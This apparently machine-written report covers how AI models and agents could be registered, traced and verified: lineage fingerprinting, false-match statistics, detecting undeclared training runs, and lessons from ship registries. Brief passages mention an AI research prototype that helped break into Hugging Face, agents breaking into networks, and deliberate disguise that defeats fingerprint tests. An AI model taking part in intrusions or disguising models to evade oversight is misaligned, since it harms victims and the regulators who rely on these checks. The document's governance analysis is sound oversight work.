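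A signature proves only that someone used the key. Under the proposal, any action signed with the key would legally count as the A-corp's, even if a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. That gives owners a reason to guard the key, but if a thief copied it, investigators relying on the register would identify the wrong people.

The signatures would be most useful in trade, where a bank or supplier can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. But an agent that breaks into a network doesn't have to show its credentials to the victim. In the story of the home internet connection, an A-corp's records would help the innocent user show what his own assistant had authorised. Those records might not identify the unknown program if it had never belonged to a registered company.

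Argentina's government sent a bill based on a similar idea to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by the same three scholars. The bill would allow companies run entirely by AI agents and require such companies to include the word "Automatizada" in their names. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personality would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. The scholars answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable keys would make them easier to control. They criticise the bill for requiring none of these. Their answer addresses who can be held responsible, but it doesn't resolve Harari's worry about how much power the agents would gain.

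### Registering the agents themselves

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of agents with three levels:

1. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
2. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections that encourage owners to register.
3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that money will be available to pay claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

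The third level would help people harmed by an agent. If the bond was for $500,000, someone who lost $300,000 could recover all of it even if the owner had no other money. An ordinary A-corp does not provide that assurance. Werbach also expects registration to produce the information insurers need, so that a market for AI insurance could grow and sustain the system without government mandates.

The two proposals differ most on what receives the identifier. An A-corp can have one agent or a thousand without changing its entry. Under Werbach's scheme, the agent receives the identifier, so someone has to decide whether the assistant and its 17 copies need one registration or 18. Requiring 18 could mean registering programs that will stop running before anyone reads their entries, while a single entry might cover copies that have since diverged.

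A voluntary system would also attract careful owners first, because they want legal protection, while those planning fraud would stay out. Insurance might help if customers refused to deal with uninsured agents, but insurers need records of losses to set sensible prices, and those records would come from a system that few people had yet joined. Arbel and colleagues favour compulsory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare, which seems more likely to reach owners who would avoid a voluntary system.

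Lawmakers could also require registration without giving agents legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. This is closer to how cars and aircraft are registered, and it avoids Harari's objection. Lawmakers would still need a rule for which copies count as one object.

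None of these entries would replace an entry for the model. If 1,000 registered agents use the same faulty model, officials need the model's name to find them. An agent's entry could list the models it calls, much as some Chinese apps must display the filing number of the model they use.

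## How a copy or descendant can be traced to a registered model

Anyone can give a file any name, so an official who finds a model needs something other than its file name to check whether it is a registered model, a descendant of one, or unrelated.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash can show that two files are identical. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. One common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

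Even a tiny edit to a file gives it a completely different hash, so similar files don't have similar hashes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone changes a single weight in a registered model, or just saves the same weights in a different file format, the hash will no longer match the one in the register.

Hashes are still useful because they reveal nothing about the weights. A developer that keeps its model secret could give the registry a hash, and officials could later use it to identify a stolen copy. But a hospital that uses a model through an API never has the file, so it can't calculate the hash.

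### Signed records of origin

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The developer calculates the file's hash, signs it with a secret key and publishes the signature with the model. A user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the check fails if someone has altered the file or substituted another. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that can sign and check models of any format or size. OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the tool, notes that the team deploying a foundation model usually did not train it, and so needs to know what it has received.

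Signed records could also document descent. In the earlier example, Ash would sign a statement giving the hash of the base model it started from, and Birch would sign one giving the hash of Ash's model. An official could follow the statements back to the registered base model. But a signature proves only who made a statement. The statement may be false, and Birch could publish its weights without signing one.

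Experience with copyright notices suggests that many people would lose or omit these records. Common open-source licences let people reuse a model or dataset freely if they keep its notice, which takes almost no effort. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that even when a dataset had complete notices, only about 28% of the models trained on it included them. Only about 6% of applications included the notices of the models they used.

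### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, five fine-tuned models and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. If IBM found a flaw and warned only the makers of those 18 models, it would miss 128 of the 146 descendants.

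The trees include only the relationships that people declare. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on the site named a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, but nobody knows how many.

Researchers also disagree about how many models have any documentation. Horwitz and colleagues reported model cards for fewer than half of models, while Laufer and colleagues found them for 67%. The site grew between the two studies, but not by enough to explain the gap, so they may have counted cards differently.

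Models further down a family tree tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that model publishers and reusers both ranked undocumented base models among the worst barriers to tracing lineage.

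Hugging Face has since grown to 2,942,466 public models, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). Only 97,940 of them, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. Officials tracing descendants could start with those, although a model with few users can still be dangerous.

### Comparing weights

When nobody has declared a model's parent, investigators can use statistical tests to look for traits it inherited from another model. Researchers call a compact record of such traits a fingerprint. Some developers also plant a secret signal in a model before release so they can recognise it later, but the tests described here use traits the model already has.

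*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that officials can use if they have both models' weights. Training starts from random weights, and developers who start separately will draw different ones. The test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

The test relies on the order of a network's hidden units, small groups of weights that each do part of the calculation in a layer. Their order is an accident of the random start, since a model with the same units in another order would give the same answers. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place. If thousands of units in one model most resemble the units in the same positions in another, the two models almost certainly share an origin. The main version of the test works as follows:

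1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, which is the probability of agreement at least this close if the null hypothesis is true.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

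Step 3 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose a layer had only five units, and units 1 to 5 of one model paired with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other. The squared differences would add to 2, so r would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If they paired with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum would be 26 and r would be −0.3. With five units, chance gives a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 24. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, it practically never does.

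Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. These formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. The test identified every related pair, with p-values that were effectively zero. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The inherited pattern can therefore survive enough further training for the EU's one-third rule to count the modified model as new. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

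Similar training data didn't cause false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no evidence of a shared origin at any of four checks during training.

This version requires both models to have the same design, and someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat it. A second version allows for different designs and some kinds of disguise. It identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its results lack the first version's mathematical guarantee, but they behaved like ordinary p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs.

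Neither version shows which of two related models is the parent, or whether they are siblings instead. An official might therefore learn that two models are related without learning which developer to contact about the original. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses this problem, but its test cases are five family trees of seven to nine models each, far smaller than Granite's.

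### Reading a merger from its fingerprint

Merging mostly averages the parent models' weights, so investigators can sometimes work out how much each parent contributed to a merged model. A reliable estimate needs a great many weights, because a single weight could fit the wrong proportions by coincidence.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that does this using samples from the same positions in every model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the whole 15-gigabyte file, and stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. They tested it on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the recipe:

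| | Parent A | Parent B | Parent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Share estimated from fingerprints | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

The estimates are close, but the tool labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tool also needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed a descendant's grandparents but not its parent, the tool divided the shares among the grandparents.

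The tool's two independent developers also tested it on 13 models with well-documented parents. It identified all 13 parents correctly and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a known descendant that they scored separately, because SOLAR's developer had increased its layers from 32 to 48. Since the tool's developers ran these tests themselves on a small sample, a registry would want someone else to repeat the results before relying on it.

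### Comparing answers

If a model runs on its developer's servers, an outsider can only compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often the two models produce the same next token. The tester avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue them the same way.

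Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the tester also compares the suspect with several control models that are not its ancestors. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a given control. The tester must reject this for every control, using a correction that keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 5%.

Suppose the tester sends 3,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,200 of them, or 40%, and with the closest control on 1,000, or 33.3%. The z-score measures this gap in units of the variation that chance would produce:

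z = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(2 × 0.367 × 0.633 / 3,000) ≈ 5.4

The 0.367 is the average of the two rates, and 0.633 is one minus that average. A z-score of 5.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 4 in 100 million, which is strong evidence against the null hypothesis. If the suspect had agreed with the possible parent on only 1,030 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.2, and the tester could not claim a match.

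Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of the 400-billion-parameter model in earlier examples, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

Using more prompts helped the test find more descendants but made its matches less reliable, because the 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Two medical models from different companies, for example, may give similar answers because they learned from similar texts, and more prompts make that similarity easier to detect. Reliability also depends on the choice of controls. In the more varied of the two collections, fewer than 10% of matches were correct when the tester used only four randomly chosen controls.

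A developer's instructions to a model can also change its answers. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes another test based on answers, warns that some existing fingerprints may shift with the prompts, how a company deploys the model, or later training. An official might therefore fail to notice that two services run the same weights.

### What distillation leaves behind

Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation, because distillation doesn't copy weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent. So far there is only weak evidence that a distilled model's answers contain a trace of the model it was distilled from.

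DeepSeek made several small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its reasoning model. Each small model therefore has two origins, R1 and the model that supplied its weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the output fingerprints of five of these models with those of 33 candidates. The model that supplied the weights ranked first in one case and second, behind a close relative, in the other four.

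Identifying the teacher model was harder. *TokenPrint* also took a fingerprint of V3, the model DeepSeek developed R1 from. The distilled models did not stand out clearly from a wider group of models linked to Chinese labs (p = 0.13). With only 13 models, the comparison could have missed a real trace, but a regulator could hardly accuse a company on this evidence.

The table summarises what each method can show if nobody tries to hide a model's origin.

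| Change to the model | Hash | Signed record | Weight test | Answer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Matches | Works if the record stays with the file | Matches | Should match if both copies run in the same way |
| Compression | No match | Needs a new statement | Often matches, but some formats are unreadable | Likely to match if behaviour stays close |
| Fine-tuning | No match | Needs a new statement | Usually matches, even after a lot of training | Usually matches |
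| Merging | No match | Needs a statement naming every parent | Can estimate the shares if the parents are on the list | Little evidence |
| Distillation | No match | Needs a statement naming the teacher | Can't detect the teacher | Unreliable |

Deliberate disguise makes all of these methods less reliable. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and don't claim their tool can withstand every attempt. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a model is unrelated to a registered one.

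### False matches

Even an accurate test produces many false matches if officials use it on enough models. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, and officials use it to look for descendants of one registered model among 100,000 unrelated ones, about as many as have more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false matches

Suppose there are also 200 real descendants, and the test finds 90% of them. Officials would have 1,180 matches, of which 180, or about 15%, were real and 1,000 were false. If they compared every model with 50 registered models, they could expect about 50,000 false matches.

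The same test is much more useful when officials already have reason to suspect particular models. If half of 100 suspects are real descendants, the test will find about 45 of them and produce, on average, less than one false match. The 90% to 95% figure for the test of Nikolić and colleagues also wouldn't hold in a search of the whole site, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their collections were descendants, a far higher share than in a search for one model's family.

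Officials could run a second test on the 1,180 matches. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 10 false matches and 162 real ones would remain. But similar training data might cause the same false matches in two tests that compare answers, so it would be better to follow an answer test with a weight test.

A stricter threshold also reduces false matches. If officials accepted only p-values below one in a billion from the main test of Zhu and colleagues, they would expect almost no false matches among 100,000 models, provided the test's assumptions held. Most fingerprints have no such guarantee. *modelDNA* had no errors in its 107 comparisons, but the true rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 false matches among 100,000 models.

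A false match can damage an innocent developer. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Even with that comparison, the correlation justified asking Huawei for its training records but didn't settle whether its model was derived from Alibaba's.

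### What a developer could deposit

A register could require a hash of the weights of every version that gets its own entry or line. This would take almost no effort, even for a service that changes weekly, and would let officials recognise exact copies. If a model is registered before training, the developer would have to add the hash afterwards, because the final weights don't exist yet.

A fingerprint would help officials recognise altered copies, but it raises more concerns about secrecy. *modelDNA*'s fingerprints contain samples of the model's weights, which a developer of a closed model may not want to hand over. The developer could instead keep the fingerprint and deposit only its hash. In a dispute, the developer would produce the fingerprint and officials would check it against the hash. An inspector would still need to confirm that the fingerprint came from the registered model.

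If outsiders can reach a model only through an API, the registry could record the model's answers to a confidential set of prompts. It would need to record new answers whenever the developer changed the model. The research doesn't yet support making any particular fingerprinting method compulsory, so a law could let the registry choose a method and replace it as better ones appear.

The simplest requirement, that developers name the parent model, may also be the most useful. If Birch had to declare that its model came from Ash's, officials who discovered a flaw in the base model could find both without testing 100,000 others. If they doubted a declaration, they could run a weight test on that one pair, where false matches are much less of a problem. If the developer of a distilled model didn't declare its teacher, officials would probably need the developer's training records or a whistleblower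 to find out.

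## Finding unregistered models and enforcing registration at home and abroad

Shipowners register mainly because ports, banks and insurers ask for registration papers, and aircraft owners face similar demands. Registries depend on these checks. In November 2026, the IMO's secretary-general asked port authorities, insurers, financial institutions and classification societies (which inspect and certify ships) to help detect fraudulent registrations, according to PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* (2026).

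Companies that check registration papers take on some risk. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that marine fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's certificate of registry to check for sanctions, and that a supplier who fuels a sanctioned ship may now face sanctions too. A company required to check AI registrations would also want a certificate it could trust.

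### Who could ask for a model's papers

Frontier AI has no ports, but several kinds of company could ask a developer for proof of registration:

| Who asks | What they could withhold | Whom they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buyer | Payment | Developers that don't sell the model |
| Cloud company | Chips | Developers with their own data centres |
| Lender or investor | Money | Developers that pay for their own work |
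| Insurer | Cover | Developers that don't buy insurance |
| Model-sharing website | A place to publish weights | Developers that keep the weights private |

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to ports in shipping, because a large training run has to use somebody's chips. Lenders would be less useful than they are in shipping, because the proposed AI registers wouldn't record lenders' claims. A bank would care about a model's registration only if losing it could stop the developer from earning money, and that depends on what buyers are required to do.

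### Buyer checks and suspension

Hadfield would penalise commercial buyers who fail to verify that a model is registered. She compares them with employers, who must check that new hires may work in the country, and with banks, which must check that a company exists before opening its account. McKernon and colleagues add the example of American pharmacies, which must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote each prescription for a controlled drug. They favour this approach because it spreads the work of enforcement, whereas a tax authority can catch only what its auditors have time to find.

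Under the proposal, fines for buyers would depend on how much they used an unregistered model and, for large organisations, on turnover. The duty could start six to 12 months after the register opened, giving buyers time to learn about it. The proposal says the duty would probably work best between businesses, since prosecuting every person who uses a chatbot would waste public money.

A buyer can't always tell whether a model must be registered. If a hospital can't find a model on the registry's public page, the developer may have broken the law, or training may have used too little compute to require an entry. The hospital can't calculate the training compute itself. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or exempt. For an exempt model, the hospital would have only the developer's word unless the registry agreed to confirm exemptions.

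These checks would turn suspension into the "off-switch" that Hadfield wants, because every commercial buyer would have to stop using a suspended model.

The off-switch works best for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registration at each call to the API. If a hospital group made a million calls a day and its software checked only once an hour, it would need just 24 checks a day, but about 42,000 calls could go through between a suspension and the next check. Checking every call would avoid this delay but make hospitals depend on the registry's computers. A registry that worked 99.9% of the time would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year. The law would have to specify whether buyers could rely on the last confirmed status during an outage.

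A sudden suspension could also harm patients if a hospital had no replacement ready. Officials could reduce that risk by suspending only some uses, or by giving hospitals a few days to switch if the delay would not be too dangerous.

If the developer is in the same country, officials could order it to turn the model off. Buyer checks are more useful when the developer is abroad and ignores the order. The foreign servers would keep running, but domestic companies could no longer lawfully pay for access to them.

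A valid registration number also doesn't prove that the server is running the registered version. *DiFR*, a 2025 paper on verifying AI services, offers a partial solution. An inspector regenerates some of the service's answers on a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and compares the tokens. In the paper's tests, 300 tokens were almost always enough to detect that a service had compressed its model to four bits per weight. The inspector needs access to the weights to run the trusted copy, so ordinary customers of a closed model couldn't use this method.

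Suspension is much weaker for an open-weight model that companies have downloaded, because their copies keep working. Suppose 5,000 businesses use such a model, 4,000 of them through six cloud services and the rest on their own machines. Officials could contact the six services in a day, but might never find all of the other 1,000 businesses.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads a model for internal use. Her claim that open-weight models are currently below the frontier because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4 looks wrong when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and both of the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, are higher. A register of frontier models therefore needs a rule for downloaded weights from the start.

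A model used only inside its developer's company has no buyer to check whether it is registered. For example, no buyer would have checked the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July. New York's law covers such models because it places the duty to register on the developer and applies to development as well as sale. Officials would still need a way to find developers that hadn't registered.

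### Looking for an undeclared run

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. At half of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million H100 hours. The earlier example of 50,000 chips for 140 days comes to 168 million hours, so a cloud company could report the booking before training began. The report would give officials a reason to ask whether the customer planned to train a model, which the booking alone wouldn't prove.

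In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could often estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was training a model or serving users, without reading the customer's data. The companies already have most of the information they would need.

The United States came close to requiring some of these reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that didn't cover American customers, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

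Developers that own their data centres have no cloud company to report them, but they still buy chips and electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment can roughly double that. A data centre with 50,000 of them could therefore need about 70 megawatts, which the local electricity company would know about.

Electricity use can also give clues about what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips work in step and often pause together. Meta reported in 2024 that when it trained Llama 3, these pauses could change its power demand by tens of megawatts. When chips are serving users, power demand usually rises and falls more smoothly over the day. But a power record can't identify a model or give an exact count of operations.

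These records become more useful when officials compare them with a register. Suppose the 50,000 chips were heavily used for 200 days, and the developer's declared run accounts for 140 of those days. In the other 60 days, the chips could have completed about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for a second run above New York's threshold. The developer may have used the chips to answer users' questions during that time, in which case its records should show it.

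Staff can tell officials what a company used its chips for. A whistleblower might know about a run too small to stand out in the power records, or about a model the company trained but never announced. One employee may know only part of a project, so officials should treat a tip as a reason to inspect, not as proof. Whistleblowers need legal protection, because few people would risk their jobs to report a missing registry entry.

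### Checking that a declared run matches its compute

A regulator can check the computation a developer declares against the number of chips it used and the length of the run. At full theoretical speed, 50,000 H100 chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 140 days. A developer that declared 10^27 must have used more chips or more time. If it declared 8 × 10^25, just under New York's threshold, its chips would have averaged only 13% of their peak speed. That is possible but low enough to justify questions, since Llama 3.1's developers seem to have achieved about a third of peak speed.

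Researchers have tried to find stronger checks. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer saves intermediate versions of a model so that others can repeat parts of the training. Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to regulation in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He suggested that software built into the chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights. Inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's training records, and governments would track who owned large numbers of chips.

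Repeating part of a run works like a financial audit, which examines a sample of a company's payments. Suppose the developer divides its run of 3 × 10^26 operations into 1,000 segments and saves the weights after each. An inspector picks 20 segments at random, repeats them with the recorded data and compares the results. If 10% of the records were false, the chance of picking at least one false segment would be:

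1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only 1% were false, the chance of detection would fall to about 18%. The check is therefore likely to expose a largely invented declaration but to miss small errors. It also requires a lot of computing. Repeating 2% of the run on 1,000 chips, which is 2% of the original number, would take another 140 days.

The repeated segments won't match the originals perfectly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an inspector has to allow some difference. Later researchers found that this allowance made the first schemes less secure than their designers had hoped. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place as described. Officials would have to account for the rest of the chips' time to rule out a second, undeclared run.

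More recent work relies on several imperfect checks at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, described six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If one approach failed, another might still reveal a false declaration. But the review warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

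Companies have made some progress on the simpler problem of locating chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The software could help an official check a hardware inventory, but it wouldn't show what models the chips had been used to train.

None of the American, European or Chinese rules described earlier requires developers to save what an inspector would need to repeat their training runs. For now, a registry would have to rely on arithmetic, business records and people. That should be enough to catch a tenfold error in a developer's figures, but not a 10% error, the margin that McKernon and colleagues want.

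### Flags of convenience

All these checks are easier when the developer, its chips and its customers are in one country. The shipping industry has much longer experience with owners who register abroad. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience" because owners may choose them for their low taxes and light rules.

According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest ship registers and together hold about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. The largest shipowning countries are Greece, China and Japan. Most of the world's shipping capacity is in open registries. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) puts their share of the fleet at more than 70%. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* gives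 55%, but counts only the ten largest open registries.

The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies. This was meant to prevent ships from flying the flag of a state with which they had no real connection. A 1956 draft by UN legal experts would have made the link a condition for other states to recognise the ship's nationality. The governments that met in 1958 kept the requirement but dropped the condition about recognition, and never defined the term.

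An international tribunal interpreted the genuine link requirement in 1999, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, which flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it didn't have to recognise the flag, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal disagreed, holding that the requirement exists to help flag states carry out their duties and doesn't give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A state that thinks a ship is poorly controlled can report this to the flag state, which must investigate.

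The ruling protected responsible open registries along with lax ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, scores flag states on 19 measures, including inspection results. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one possible weakness. The association has an interest in defending these registries, but inspection results are useful evidence. They suggest that a registry can do its job even when the owner is far away, if it has competent inspectors and is willing to remove bad ships.

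Cavalcanti de Mello Filho therefore thinks the legal test should be whether a flag state is willing to control its ships, rather than whether it is able to. He uses the shipping press's term "flags of deceit" for states that knowingly shelter unsafe or illegal ships. In his view, other states may refuse to respect such a state's exclusive authority over its ships, even though the registrations remain valid. This conclusion depends on his narrow reading of the *Saiga* ruling, which a court might not accept. He also recommends contacting the flag state first, because a government that has handed its registry to a private company may not know what the company is doing.

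Diplomacy has sometimes persuaded countries to remove ships from their registers. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from CREA, a research centre on energy and air pollution, reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned ship in Russia's "shadow fleet", which consists largely of old tankers that carry oil in spite of Western sanctions. The Cook Islands had little money to lose by removing the roughly 50 ageing tankers it added in 2024, because it expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its whole registry.

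### False flags

A ship flies a false flag when it claims a nationality that no state has given it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first brought the problem to IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 ships using its flag without permission, according to IMO.

The number of ships on IMO's list of false flags has since grown quickly. *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) puts it at 470 at the end of 2025 and 550 three months later. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) puts it at 587 by late November 2026. That is a rise of 25% in eleven months. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, since IMO adds a ship only after someone reports its false flag.

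Fraudsters have created fake ship registries, with convincing websites and forged certificates. The analytics firm Windward has identified 22 of them, some in the names of countries that don't run an international registry. It counted 275 tankers using these registries' flags in the second quarter of 2026, down from 290 in the first. About 90% of the tankers were under Western sanctions.

A ship without a nationality lacks the protection of a flag, and the law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. On 1 December 2026, a European Union naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on that suspicion, and the ship's documents confirmed it.

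Detentions have reduced the number of Russian shadow-fleet vessels under false flags from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to CREA. But many of the vessels kept sailing by moving to Russia's own register, which grew by 36% in 18 months. About 56% of the ships that joined it in that time had flown a false flag after coming under sanctions.

These ships now have valid papers, but they may be no safer. Enforcement made the registers more accurate without making anyone take better care of the ships. In March 2026, the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board. Russia did not try to salvage it, leaving Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

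### A model in four countries

An AI model can involve even more countries than a ship. Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells access to a hospital in New York. Each country can reach a different part of the business:

| Place | What officials can reach there | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The company's directors, staff and accounts | Demand records or fine the company |
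| United Arab Emirates | The chips used for training | Inspect the data centre and check the declared run |
| Ireland | The servers that run the model | Order the operator to stop the copies there |
| New York | The hospital and its payments | Forbid the purchase of an unregistered model |

A ship needs a single nationality because it sails the high seas. The model doesn't need one because every data centre is already in some country's territory. It can be registered in all four places without any conflict over which country's law applies in each data centre.

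This also makes a flag of convenience less useful to AI developers. A shipowner benefits from a Liberian flag because other states generally have to respect it, but no treaty obliges New York to accept another country's registration of an AI model. If New York had adopted buyer checks and the Canadian company registered only in a country with very light rules, the hospital would still need to find the model in New York's register. Registering in the most lenient country would become a problem only if countries agreed to accept each other's entries.

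The problem of false flags applies more directly to AI. A dishonest seller could copy the logo that McKernon and colleagues propose or invent a registration number, and a fraudster could set up a fake AI registry as easily as a fake shipping one. IMO's guidelines encourage flag states to offer an official website where anyone can check a certificate in real time. An AI registry should do the same, and buyers should look up the entry there instead of trusting the seller's certificate.

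### Market access, recognition and international declarations

The simplest way for a country to register foreign developers is to make registration a condition of selling there. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign providers that offer models in its market, and most of them must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. New York's registration duty also applies to foreign developers, and neither law depends on help from the developer's home country.

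Market access gives large economies much more influence than it gives small ones. A developer that expected to earn $60,000 a year in a small country might withdraw instead of registering if a filing cost $100,000. A country also can't use market access to enforce registration of a model that its developer uses only abroad, or one that people download free from a foreign website.

Mutual recognition would help small countries by letting a developer file once. If a developer had four models to register in ten countries, and each country required it to confirm each model's entry twice a year, it would have to make 80 confirmations a year with separate registers but only eight with full recognition. McKernon and colleagues want national registers to use compatible standards for a similar reason.

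But full recognition would recreate the problem of open registries, since the least careful registry could give a developer access to all ten markets. Countries could avoid this by accepting a common form and identification number while each keeps the power to check or suspend entries. This would save developers most of the paperwork without requiring countries to trust each other's judgement. Countries would also need to warn each other about suspensions. The IMO recommends similar cooperation on ships to discourage "flag hopping", in which an owner keeps changing flags to escape enforcement.

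International declarations would go further, because governments would tell each other about training runs whether or not anyone planned to sell the models abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention works somewhat like this. Member states declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, and international inspectors can visit some of them. To make these declarations, each government first has to collect the information from its own companies.

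The most ambitious AI proposals combine declarations with limits on training. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the earlier estimates, the ban would have prohibited training Llama 3.1. A government that opposed such a ban might still accept a duty to declare the largest runs.

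Today's voluntary reporting is far more limited. Since 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. The answers describe company practices but don't provide a list of training runs.

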